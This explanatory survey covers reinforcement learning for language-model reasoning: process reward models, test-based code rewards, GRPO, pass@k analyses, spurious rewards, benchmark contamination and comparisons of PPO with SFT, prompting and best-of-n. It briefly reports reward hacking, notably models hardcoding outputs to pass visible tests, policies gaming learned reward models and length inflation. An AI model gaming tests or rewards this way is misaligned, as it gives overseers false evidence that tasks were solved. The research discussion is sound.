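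The process reward model picked a solution with the right answer for 78.2% of 500 MATH problems, choosing from 1,860 solutions to each. It could find a correct solution even when almost all the others were wrong. For example, GPT-4 solved one trigonometry problem only 0.1% of the time, so about two of its 1,860 attempts would have been right, and the reward model chose a correct one.

The team also used recent American exams that were too new to be in GPT-4's pretraining data. This table shows the share of questions solved with 100 solutions for each:

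| Exam | Questions | Outcome reward model | Majority vote | Process reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 68.9% | 80.0% | 86.7% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 68.9% | 71.7% | 80.0% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 77.8% | 82.2% | 86.7% |
| AMC 10 and 12 (maths competitions) | 84 | 49.1% | 32.8% | 53.2% |
| All | 234 | 63.8% | 61.3% | 72.9% |

The process reward model did best on every exam, but the two reward models had trained on different solutions, so the comparison isn't entirely fair. The researchers repeated it with smaller models trained on identical solutions. Their large process reward model labelled the steps, because human labels would have cost too much. Step labels again gave better results, whatever the amount of training data.

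Lightman and colleagues argue that this is consistent with DeepMind's results, because their own trend suggests that a few step labels are about as useful as many outcome labels. Step labels also provide more information about difficult problems, because they show where an attempt went wrong. Most attempts at a hard problem fail, so learning only that one has failed adds little.

These experiments show that step labels make a better selector, but they may not make a better reward for training. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that training directly on such a selector's scores can raise the reward without improving the reasoning.

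### Rewarding programs that pass tests

Computer programs can be checked too, by running them on test cases. Le, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *CodeRL*, trained a 770-million-parameter model at Salesforce with this reward:

| Result | Reward |
|---|---|
| The program doesn't compile | −1.0 |
| It crashes when run | −0.6 |
| It runs but fails a test | −0.3 |
| It passes every test | +1.0 |

Like the reward shaping used for story plots, the different penalties give the model something to learn from even when no program passes. The researchers also trained a second network to predict the test result and used it to decide which parts of a program to reward.

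On APPS, a set of difficult programming problems, Le and colleagues' system solved just over 2% of problems with one attempt, over 6% with five and over 20% with 1,000. They reported these as the best results at the time. But they had also improved the model's pretraining and given the system a way to repair failed programs, so the scores don't show how much reinforcement learning contributed.

Tests, like answer keys, can reward faulty solutions. *RLTF* (2023), which also trained models on test results, reports that models sometimes took a shortcut on a benchmark that includes the tests in the prompt. If a test requires a squaring function to return 9 when given 3, a model can write a program that returns 9 whenever the input is 3.

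### GRPO and DeepSeek

PPO's value function takes a lot of memory. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the algorithm that researchers later used to train story writers. It keeps PPO's clip but replaces the value function with a group of solutions to the same problem. As *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) sets out, the advantage of solution i is

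Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation of rewards in the group).

Suppose the model writes eight solutions, and a program gives 1 to each right answer and 0 to each wrong one.

| Right answers out of eight | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 0 or 8 | no signal | no signal |

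GRPO strongly reinforces a rare right answer on a hard problem and strongly penalises a rare wrong answer on an easy one. STaR ignored wrong solutions, but GRPO makes them less likely. The model still learns nothing from a problem it always fails, which STaR's hints were meant to address. Some versions of GRPO leave out groups of answers that are all correct or all wrong.

DeepSeek applied GRPO to a model with 7 billion parameters that had already gone through SFT. Its score rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH. The final GSM8K score is slightly above the 87.3% of DeepMind's best system, which used a model ten times the size and 96 solutions per problem. But DeepSeek's model had made most of its progress on GSM8K before reinforcement learning began.

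*Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) attributes GRPO's popularity to its efficiency and to the success of DeepSeek-R1, a model DeepSeek released in 2025 and trained to reason at length. *Reasoning Curriculum* uses correctness as the only reward for maths and leaves out the KL penalty so that the model explores more freely. Omitting the penalty is easier to justify with a verifiable reward than with a learned one, because a program that compares two numbers stays equally reliable however much the policy changes.

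### Maths training in 2026

Checking only the final answer leaves the working unsupervised, and researchers are still looking for a reliable way to reward individual steps. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that process reward models bring back the weakness that answer checking had removed, because they are learned models that a policy can game. It proposes having a program check each step against formal rules instead, which requires steps in a form the program can check.

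*LeanPRM* (2026) keeps the learned judge but tries to get better labels. It uses Lean, a language in which a computer can verify proofs, to help label the steps of proofs written in ordinary language. It then uses reinforcement learning to train a 4-billion-parameter model to find the faulty steps. The reward counts correct and incorrect steps separately, so the model can't score well by approving or rejecting every step. One of the models it is compared with was trained on OpenAI's 800,000 step labels from 2023.

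GRPO is still the usual starting point for experiments with small models. *Improving Reasoning with Rollout Agreement for Group-Based Policy Optimization* (2026) tests an addition that uses agreement among a model's own solutions. Across five maths benchmarks, the addition raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average score by 6.0 points over ordinary GRPO (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.6). The gain fell to 2.1 points when the model had four attempts at each problem. Training took just over 11 hours.

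The resulting model solved 55.3% of the problems in OlympiadBench and 80.0% of those in AMC23. The AMC23 problems come from the same competitions as the AMC questions in OpenAI's 2023 test, 53.2% of which were solved by using a process reward model to choose among 100 GPT-4 solutions. The questions were different, and OpenAI's were too recent for GPT-4 to have seen, whereas the AMC23 problems have been public for years and may be in a newer model's training data. Even so, a model this small now does well on a type of problem that was difficult for GPT-4 three years earlier.

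## Does reinforcement learning teach new ways of solving problems, or make known ones more reliable?

Reinforcement learning mostly makes known ways of solving problems more reliable, judging by experiments on open models between 2024 and 2026. A trained model gets far more problems right on its first attempt, but when researchers allow hundreds of attempts, the model from before training often solves as many or more. Training does let models solve some problems that the starting model failed 256 times, though in one careful test, the model after standard training could no longer solve more problems than it had newly learned to solve. Maths scores can also mislead. One popular family of models improved even when its rewards were random, and it had apparently memorised some of the test questions.

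### Reliability and reach

Pass@k separates the two possibilities. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A model that solves a problem in 5% of attempts has a pass@1 of 0.05. Its pass@64, the chance that at least one of 64 attempts succeeds, is 1 − 0.95⁶⁴, or about 0.96. If training raises the success rate to 90%, pass@1 rises eighteenfold, while pass@64 rises only from 0.96 to almost 1. The model has become much more reliable at a problem it could already solve.

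Training can even raise one measure and lower the other. For example, a model might solve each of two problems 5% of the time before training, then solve the first 90% of the time and the second never.

| | Average pass@1 | Average pass@64 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.05 | 0.96 |
| After training | 0.45 | 0.50 |

To reduce noise, researchers usually draw n samples, with n at least as large as k, and count the c correct ones. They then work out how often a random choice of k samples would include a correct one:

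pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. With one correct answer among four samples, pass@2 is 1 − 3/6 = 0.5.

### Exploration in 2024

An early test came from Havrilla, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Meta's Llama 2 models on GSM8K with PPO and expert iteration. These are the results at 7 billion parameters:

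| Training | Single answer correct | Pass@96 |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, two passes through the data | 36% | 76% |
| SFT, four passes | 41% | 72% |
| Two passes of SFT, then PPO | 43% | 80% |
| Four passes of SFT, then PPO | 44% | 77% |
| Expert iteration | 48% | 80% |

Extra SFT improved single answers but lowered pass@96, because the model's solutions became more alike. Reinforcement learning improved both, because the model kept producing fresh solutions to learn from. But the best pass@96 was only 4 points above the light SFT model's. Havrilla and colleagues concluded that their models were not discovering solutions beyond what light SFT could find in the same number of attempts. PPO also reached its best scores after only about 60,000 samples, and rewarding intermediate steps brought little benefit. They argued that pretraining makes exploration possible but also keeps the model close to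 solutions it can already produce.

Their results without SFT look different. A 13-billion-parameter model with two worked examples in its prompt solved 3% of problems with one answer and 27% with many attempts. After PPO, the figures were 41% and 83%. Reinforcement learning had roughly tripled the share of problems the prompted model could solve with many attempts, but the result was no higher than the SFT model's pass@96 of 84%.

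### The base model catches up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, made the comparison on a larger scale. For maths, they compared base models, which are pretrained models with no further training, with versions that other groups had trained on checked answers. The base models were Alibaba's Qwen2.5, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and Meta's Llama 3.1, with 8 billion. They used six maths benchmarks, and also ran tests on programming and on problems with pictures.

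The trained models solved more problems than the base models when each had one attempt per problem (k = 1). Once k reached the tens or hundreds, the base models matched and then passed them. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at k = 128.

The team also trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others:

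| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the gain in reliability came early in training, before most of the decline in the range of problems the model could solve given many attempts. That decline was avoidable, since three of the six algorithms tested matched the base model's pass@256 (the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts) on these problems or beat it by less than a point, though none raised it much.

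The results on individual problems are similar. On the 2024 AIME, an American competition with 30 questions, the trained model solved 19, and the base model solved the same 19 and four more. On a batch of programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the base model did not solve.

Yue and colleagues also found that the base model gave a fairly high probability to the trained model's solutions, though they checked this on only two problems. They conclude that the base model limits what current reinforcement learning can achieve. Distillation, in which a model trains on a stronger model's solutions, raised pass@k above the base model's for every k they tested.

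### Lucky answers

A high pass@k could come from guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have a 64% chance of including the right one.

Yue and colleagues therefore read the working on problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On the AIME, they first removed questions that the model could occasionally answer without any working. The base model had sound working for five of six hard questions (leaving out one doubtful case), and the trained model for four of six. These samples are small, but the programming results support the findings, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

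Judging the working isn't easy, though. One of the two base-model solutions that the team prints as correct is for a problem about how many of a town's 900 people own all four of certain items. The solution adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, then adds 437 and 468 to get 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancel, so the answer, 73, is right. The final method is valid, which makes this more than a guess, but a strict reader would have marked the working wrong.

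### Why training loses solutions

Training reinforces the correct solutions the model samples, and it samples common ones more often. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds mathematically that, without a KL penalty, the policy collapses onto the valid strategies that were most likely at the start. Suppose a model solves a problem by one method 30% of the time and by another 10% of the time. With a very weak penalty, the optimal policy keeps their ratio and uses them 75% and 25% of the time. Without a penalty, the second method disappears. Losing it does no harm on this problem, but the model may need it for another.

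In practice, the penalty does not reliably solve the problem. When Yue and colleagues added a small one, pass@1 stayed about the same, but pass@128 was much lower than without it.

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces the losses from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) to problems that the base model rarely solves. If a model solves a problem 2% of the time, all eight attempts in a group fail 85% of the time. The model can therefore settle on a wrong approach before it produces a right one during training. The paper proposes a method to protect these rare solutions, but says the method does not find solutions the base model lacks.

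### Problems the base model never solved

A model's overall pass@256 could fall even though it learned to solve some new problems, if it lost the ability to solve more old ones. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, looked for such gains in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version of Qwen2.5 with extra maths pretraining.

In each round of training, the model made eight attempts at each problem. If one of the eight succeeds, the estimated chance of solving that problem at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) is already 1 − (7/8)²⁵⁶, which is 1 to 14 decimal places. Further training on the problem can't meaningfully raise that chance, but it can make the model's solutions less varied. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training data, average pass@1 on two hard benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while average pass@256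 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

Chen and colleagues then tracked the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. The model learned to solve some of them, mostly early in training, but lost the ability to solve a larger number of other problems.

Chance could produce some of these gains. If the base model solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average, it has a 60% chance of failing all of its first 256 attempts. It would then have a 40% chance of solving the problem in another 256 attempts, even without training.

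This objection applies less to a second experiment, which scored every problem in the benchmarks, not just the earlier failures. The researchers trained the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, and its pass@256 rose above the base model's on both benchmarks they report. Ordinary GRPO gets no training signal when every attempt at a problem fails, but this experiment counted each wrong attempt as −1, so training made those attempts less likely and other responses more likely.

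Their finished method, Bayesian Boundary Gating, gives most weight to problems with no successes. This table shows pass@256, with plain REINFORCE for comparison:

| Benchmark | Base model | REINFORCE | Bayesian Boundary Gating |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 96.2% | 92.0% | 96.6% |
| OlympiadBench | 78.5% | 68.7% | 78.5% |
| MinervaMath | 80.9% | 72.4% | 81.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 53.3% | 50.0% | 63.3% |

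On the first three benchmarks, the method prevented a loss but hardly widened the range of problems the model could solve. The ten-point gain on AIME 2025 amounts to three more problems out of 30. Chen and colleagues tested the method only on models of about 7 billion parameters and with one set of training problems.

Another reply is that most experiments stop too soon. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) argues that prolonged training brings out more diverse reasoning. Longer runs sometimes became unstable or stopped improving, so the researchers periodically replaced the reference model in the KL penalty with the current policy. The formula for the optimal policy shows what this allows. If each stage reaches its optimum, m stages lead to

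ρ(y|x) · exp(m × r(x, y) / β),

which is the same as training once with a penalty m times weaker. The policy can then raise a very unlikely solution much further, provided that training samples it at some point.

A curriculum, which orders the training problems by difficulty, could make that more likely by preparing the model for harder problems. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims that training with a curriculum can take a model beyond its base model's capacity.

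### New problems from familiar steps

The distinction between learning new methods and making known ones more reliable may be partly false. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the chance of solving a long problem falls exponentially with the number of steps. If a model gets each step of a 20-step problem right half the time, it solves the whole problem about once in a million attempts, so 256 attempts would almost certainly all fail. If practice on shorter problems raises its accuracy to 95% per step, it solves the long problem about 36% of the time.

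Measured by pass@256, the model has gained a new ability, although it has learned no new kind of step. This could explain how standard training lets models solve some problems they could not solve before. Solving a new problem therefore does not prove that a model has found a new method.

### Random rewards that raised scores

If training mainly brings out what a model can already do, the reward may not need to be accurate. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Spurious Rewards* by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on several kinds of reward, some of them useless as a guide to correctness. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, the 500-problem test set that OpenAI had used in its work on step labels.

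| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 points |
| The starting model's most common answer | 27.1 points |
| A known wrong answer | 24.1 points |
| Chance (a coin toss for each solution) | 21.4 points |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 points |

Llama models and the Allen Institute's OLMo 2, by contrast, usually got no better or got worse when trained with random or wrong rewards. OLMo 2 improved substantially only when the reward was for correct answers.

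One cause seems to be that the Qwen maths models already often wrote code before this training. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote a Python program as part of its working in 65% of its answers, though it could not run the program and made up the output. Those answers were right 61% of the time, compared with 28% for the others. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share of answers containing code above 90%. Making the model start with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training, but more than halved the score of Llama 3.1 8B. Rewarding Qwen for including the required box no longer helped if answers containing code earned no reward.

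On average, random rewards push each token's probability up as often as down. Shao and colleagues attribute their bias towards common habits to the clip that GRPO keeps from PPO. With the usual limit of 20% per round, the clip's bounds for a token with a probability of 0.9 are 0.72 and 1.08. Since a probability cannot exceed 1, the clip never restrains this token's rise, but it does restrain a fall below 0.72. Likely tokens therefore tend to become likelier still, which strengthens common habits. When the researchers removed the clip, the steady improvement disappeared, and scores in repeated runs went up or down by chance.

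*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) gives a different account, in which clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's outputs are. Its training problems came from datasets not listed among Qwen2.5-Math's sources.

### Had the models seen the test?

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suspected that Qwen's pretraining data included the test problems. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, they gave models the first 60% of each problem's text and checked whether the models could complete the rest word for word.

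| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| MinervaMath | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% |

Qwen also correctly answered 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems from this incomplete text, often without enough information to work out the answer. On LiveMathBench, the newest set, it correctly answered 2%.

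Wu and colleagues had a program generate long arithmetic expressions that no model could have seen. Rewarding correct answers steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B, beyond what they took to be the base model's upper limit. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly damaged the model. Shao and colleagues' own results on AIME 2025 fit this pattern, as rewards for anything other than correct answers changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

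Memorised answers can't be the whole explanation, because Shao and colleagues found that Qwen stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar problems. However, it stopped using code when they rewrote the problem with a different story. Qwen may therefore have memorised some answers and also learned to solve familiar types of question with code. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the memorised answers to particular layers of the model. But it counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which assumes part of what the paper sets out to explain.

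Some of the gains may not have required training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked seven popular papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, and found that most had reported scores for the starting models well below those in Qwen's releases or in standardised tests. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the starting model did when tested properly. The starting models' reported scores were usually too low because of unsuitable prompts, sampling settings or ways of extracting the answer. If a model learns only to put its answer where the marking program can find it, its score will rise even though its maths has not improved.

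Contamination matters less for Yue and colleagues' main finding. Memorised answers would give a base model an unfair advantage at large k on MATH-500, but base models also overtook trained ones on Minerva, which the Qwen models could hardly complete, and in the tests with Llama.

### What would settle the dispute

To show that training adds only reliability, researchers would have to find that a base model can solve nearly everything its trained version solves, with sound working and in a reasonable number of attempts. Yue and colleagues come close to showing this for several models and ordinary training runs. The result always depends on how many attempts are allowed, though, because no model has an absolute limit on what it can solve, and even random typing would produce a proof given enough attempts.

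To show that reinforcement learning had taught a model new abilities, researchers would need to test it on problems written after its pretraining. The base model should fail these problems in repeated sets of samples, with a prompt that suits it, and the trained model should solve them with correct working. To show that the model had also learned a new method, researchers would have to compare the solutions, because more reliable steps could produce the same scores. Chen and colleagues took a step towards such a test by training on problems the model had failed, but most of their benchmarks predate the model, and they judged solutions by the final answer.

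The 2026 papers broadly agree that standard training can make a model lose rare correct solutions. They still differ on whether choosing better training problems can substantially expand the range of problems a model can solve, or only keep that range from shrinking.

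## How much of the gain came from reinforcement learning itself?

Reinforcement learning produced only part of the gain, and few experiments measured how much. In 2021, OpenAI found that choosing the best of 64 answers improved a question-answering model more than PPO did. Later researchers got much of a chatbot's helpfulness by training it on 1,000 good examples or by writing a good prompt, though this works less well for maths. In another experiment, a reward for length alone reproduced nearly all of PPO's measured improvement over supervised fine-tuning. The strongest argument for reinforcement learning is that it improves a model's single answer, which avoids generating dozens of answers each time.

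### Four ingredients

The main comparisons are between a model trained with reinforcement learning and one trained without it, but the two usually differ in other ways too. Four factors can each improve the outputs, so each needs its own comparison.

| Ingredient | Comparison that isolates it |
|---|---|
| Better data | The same training method with better examples |
| Imitation | SFT against the pretrained model with a good prompt |
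| Selection | Best-of-n from a model against one output from the same model |
| Reinforcement learning | PPO against best-of-n or fine-tuning on selected outputs, with the same reward model |

InstructGPT's 73% win rate over its SFT model combines the effects of the labelers' rankings, new prompts and PPO, so it doesn't isolate the effect of any one of them.

### The missing test of better examples

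In OpenAI's 2020 work on summaries, the SFT models learned only from Reddit users' summaries of their own posts, while the preference-trained models also learned from labelers' comparisons. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge that a fair test would have required labelers to spend a similar amount of time writing high-quality summaries for SFT, but they did not run it because it was "prohibitively expensive".

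The SFT models were also at a slight disadvantage because the team stored their weights at lower precision than the PPO models' weights and forgot to correct this before the human evaluations. The team estimates that the correction would have helped less than making the models 20% larger, so the difference in precision can't explain the main results.

The lack of examples from careful writers is more important. Preference training clearly improved on imitation of Reddit users, but it might have improved much less on imitation of careful writers. The closest available comparison is OpenAI's later experiment on summarizing chunks of books, where reinforcement learning did better than imitation with less labeler time.

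### A thousand good examples

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested how well a model could perform when trained on good examples without any reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 prompts and their answers. They chose three quarters of these for quality from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and other online sources, and wrote most of the rest themselves in a consistent, helpful style.

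Crowdworkers then compared LIMA with other models on 300 prompts. The table counts ties in LIMA's favour.

| Opponent | LIMA's answer at least as good |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's DaVinci003, trained with RLHF | 65% |
| Google's Bard | 58% |
| Anthropic's Claude | 46% |
| GPT-4 | 43% |

The table shows that a model can compete with an RLHF-trained product after SFT alone. It doesn't show what reinforcement learning added to any of the opponents, because they started from different pretrained models. Zhou and colleagues also didn't train LIMA further with reinforcement learning, which might have improved it.

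The comparison with Alpaca is better controlled. Alpaca started from the same LLaMa model and was trained on 52,000 examples, yet people tended to prefer LIMA. In smaller tests, ChatGPT scored the answers of a 7-billion-parameter model on a six-point scale. Filtering the Stack Exchange training answers for quality raised the average score by 0.5 points, while using up to 16 times as many examples brought no improvement. Adding 30 conversations to LIMA's training data raised the share of excellent replies in conversation from 45% to 76%.

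Zhou and colleagues explain these results with the superficial alignment hypothesis, which is that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and later training teaches it which style and format to use with users. They acknowledge that good examples take a lot of mental effort to write. They also say LIMA was less robust than commercial products, as an unlucky sample or a hostile prompt could produce a weak answer.

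### A prompt instead of training

If later training mostly teaches style, a prompt might have the same effect. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) first measured how much that training had changed the models' choice of words. They had a chat model write an answer, then checked how the pretrained model ranked each token given the same preceding text. The pretrained model ranked the chat model's token first 77.7% of the time and in its top three 92.2% of the time. The remaining tokens were mostly words such as "However", "Thank" and "sorry".

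These percentages understate the change. In an answer of 200 tokens, about 16 would fall outside the pretrained model's top three, and one of them could turn the answer into a refusal. The pretrained model also continued from the chat model's text, so it never had to start a good answer itself.

The researchers then tested URIAL, a prompt of about 1,000 tokens that puts general instructions and three example answers before the user's request. OpenAI's models scored the answers to 1,000 requests on qualities such as helpfulness, factuality and safety, using a scale of 1 to 5.

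| Pretrained model | Simple prompt | URIAL | Chat version (SFT and RLHF) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

The prompt recovered about 90% of the gain from training for the smaller model and all of it for the larger one. But the prompt benefited from earlier reinforcement learning, because Lin and colleagues modelled their example answers on the style of ChatGPT and GPT-4, including the numbered lists that they think those models learned from human feedback. Copying a style that people like is much easier than discovering it. They also say that tasks such as maths and coding may still need training.

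URIAL did less well in later tests. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024) ran it on more models, using MT-Bench, a test in which each request has a follow-up. Only Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B, both used by Lin and colleagues, matched their fine-tuned versions. Scores on the follow-up requests were much worse, perhaps because the prompt contained no example of a longer conversation.

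*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024), which used benchmarks with objective answers, calls the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification". A handful of examples taught a model the style of a maths solution, but its accuracy kept improving with more examples. This is consistent with LIMA's finding that extra examples didn't help, because ChatGPT had scored LIMA-style answers for general helpfulness, which depends more on style.

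*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) measures how much extra information a model needs to do well at a task. Pretrained models could perform strongly, but they typically needed a program of megabytes to gigabytes to do so. After further training, a far shorter program was enough. On this account, the ability comes from pretraining, but making it easy to use takes substantial work. All these papers test post-training as a whole, so their results apply to SFT as much as to reinforcement learning.

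### Best-of-n against PPO

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) compared selection with reinforcement learning, using the same reward model for both. The researchers gave GPT-3 a text-only web browser, with commands to search, follow links and quote passages, and trained it to answer questions from Reddit and cite references. For SFT, they used about 6,000 demonstrations by people using the same browser. They trained the reward model on about 16,000 comparisons of answers.

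At 175 billion parameters, people preferred the PPO model to the SFT model 58% of the time. They preferred the best of 64 answers from the SFT model to a single answer from it 68% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, these win rates correspond to score gains of 0.32 and 0.75, so selection improved the answers more than twice as much as PPO did. Choosing among the PPO model's answers was hardly better than choosing among the SFT model's.

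Nakano and colleagues suggest several reasons. With 64 attempts, the system can visit many more websites and judge afterwards which visits were useful. The reward model had trained mostly on answers from SFT and best-of-n, so PPO may have found its weaknesses more easily. PPO also needs careful tuning, and it makes a model's answers less varied, so there are fewer distinct answers to choose from.

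The SFT model needed careful tuning too. When the researchers adjusted the length of its training and the randomness of its sampling, much of PPO's original lead over it disappeared. Any experiment that tunes PPO more carefully than SFT will therefore overstate the gain from reinforcement learning.

Nakano and colleagues also found that each doubling of the number of demonstrations raised the model's reward score by about 0.13. If that trend continued, matching PPO's gain of 0.32 would take about two and a half doublings, from 6,000 demonstrations to roughly 33,000. This is a long extrapolation, but it suggests that training on more demonstrations could have replaced PPO here, though collecting them would have taken a great deal of human work.

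### How far each method moves the model

Best-of-n changes the probability that the user sees each output, even though it doesn't change the model. As Lambert points out, researchers can therefore measure the KL divergence of best-of-n from the starting model and compare it with PPO's.

Let u be the share of the starting model's outputs that a given output beats on reward. For a single sample, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n samples, high values are more likely, and the probability of each output changes by a factor of n × uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the selected outputs. Since log u averages −1/n for those outputs,

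KL = log n + (n − 1) × (−1/n) = log n − (n − 1)/n.

For n = 64, the formula gives 4.16 − 0.98, or about 3.2. The result doesn't depend on the task or the reward model, but it assumes that no two samples tie. In the earlier toy case with only three possible outputs, the formula gives 0.64 for best-of-4, while the true figure is 0.52.

Stiennon and colleagues give these figures for their summarisers:

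| Method | KL from the SFT model |
|---|---|
| Best-of-8 | 1.2 |
| Best-of-64 | 3.2 |
| Best-of-512 | 5.2 |
| PPO, 6.7 billion parameters | 14.0 |
| PPO, 1.3 billion parameters | 18.0 |

Best-of-n would need about 3.3 million samples per summary to move as far as the larger PPO model. But when Stiennon and colleagues compared PPO and best-of-n policies with the same average reward, labelers judged the two policies' summaries about equally good, even though the PPO policy had moved further. Some of PPO's changes evidently did not increase the reward. Stiennon and colleagues report the labelers' comparison without printing the data.

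This result suggests that the quality of the summaries came mainly from the reward model, and that PPO and best-of-n are two ways of using it. In practice, best-of-n needs more computation than PPO for every answer. Lambert notes that companies now use related techniques in the "Pro" tiers of their chat products, where customers pay for the extra computation.

### How much was just length?

Length explained about a third of preference training's lead over SFT on Reddit summaries. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) found that length had a larger effect in question answering and conversation. They trained 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models with PPO on three sets of preferences: the WebGPT comparisons, pairs of Stack Exchange answers ranked by users' votes, and RLCD, a set of conversations with machine-made preferences.

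A model can earn more reward by writing longer answers, even if its answers at any given length are no better. Suppose every short answer scores 0 and every long one scores 1. If training raises the share of long answers from 20% to 80%, the average reward rises from 0.2 to 0.8, although short and long answers still score the same as before. Singhal and colleagues therefore sorted answers into 20-token length ranges and measured how much the reward rose within each range.

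| | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before PPO, in tokens | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Total gain in reward | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Share of the gain not due to length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |

The Stack Exchange answers were already close to the maximum length before PPO, which probably explains why length mattered less there.

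Next, the researchers discarded the reward model and ran PPO with a reward that depended only on length:

reward = 1 − |length / target − 1|.

With the WebGPT target of 156 tokens, an answer of 100 tokens scores 0.64, one of 156 scores 1, and one of 230 scores 0.53. The next table shows how often simulated judges built from OpenAI's models preferred each system to the SFT model.

| System | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
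|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| PPO with the length reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| PPO with the length reward, no KL penalty | 53% | 58% | 51% |
| Longest of eight SFT answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

On these datasets, training with the reward model gave almost no gain beyond training on word count alone. The judges may have favoured long answers, but that can't fully explain the result. On WebGPT and RLCD, they preferred the length-trained model's answers to the longest of eight SFT answers, even though the latter was longer on average. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty discouraged the model from filling space with repetition, so it learned to add description instead.

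The reward models seem to have been the weak point. On WebGPT, the reward model agreed with human preferences 61.5% of the time. When the researchers balanced its training data so that long answers were no longer preferred more often, the figure fell to 52.6%, close to guessing. However, rescaling the rewards during PPO cut the average WebGPT answer from 230 tokens to 128, and the judges liked the shorter answers about as much.

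Developers can make a model's answers longer by using longer SFT examples or by asking for longer answers in the prompt. The gains that Singhal and colleagues trace to length are therefore poor evidence that the model needed reinforcement learning.

### Preferences without PPO

Developers can also train a model on preferences without running PPO. *Llama 2* (2023) describes fine-tuning Meta's chat models on the best of several sampled answers. Meta used only this method until the fourth version of its preference training, and then added PPO as a second step. The "RLHF" model that Lin and colleagues compared with their prompt therefore learned a good deal by imitating selected answers.

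Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which dates from 2023, does away with both the separate reward model and the sampling during training. It starts from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, in which π(y|x) is proportional to ρ(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β). Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)] + a constant for the prompt.

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the constant cancels. Putting the expression into the reward model's pairwise loss gives a loss for the policy itself:

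loss = −log σ( β log [π(preferred) / ρ(preferred)] − β log [π(other) / ρ(other)] ).

At the start, π equals ρ and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the other, the logarithms of π/ρ are 0.69 and −0.69, a difference of 1.39. Multiplying this by β = 0.5 gives 0.69, σ(0.69) is 0.67, and the loss falls to 0.41.

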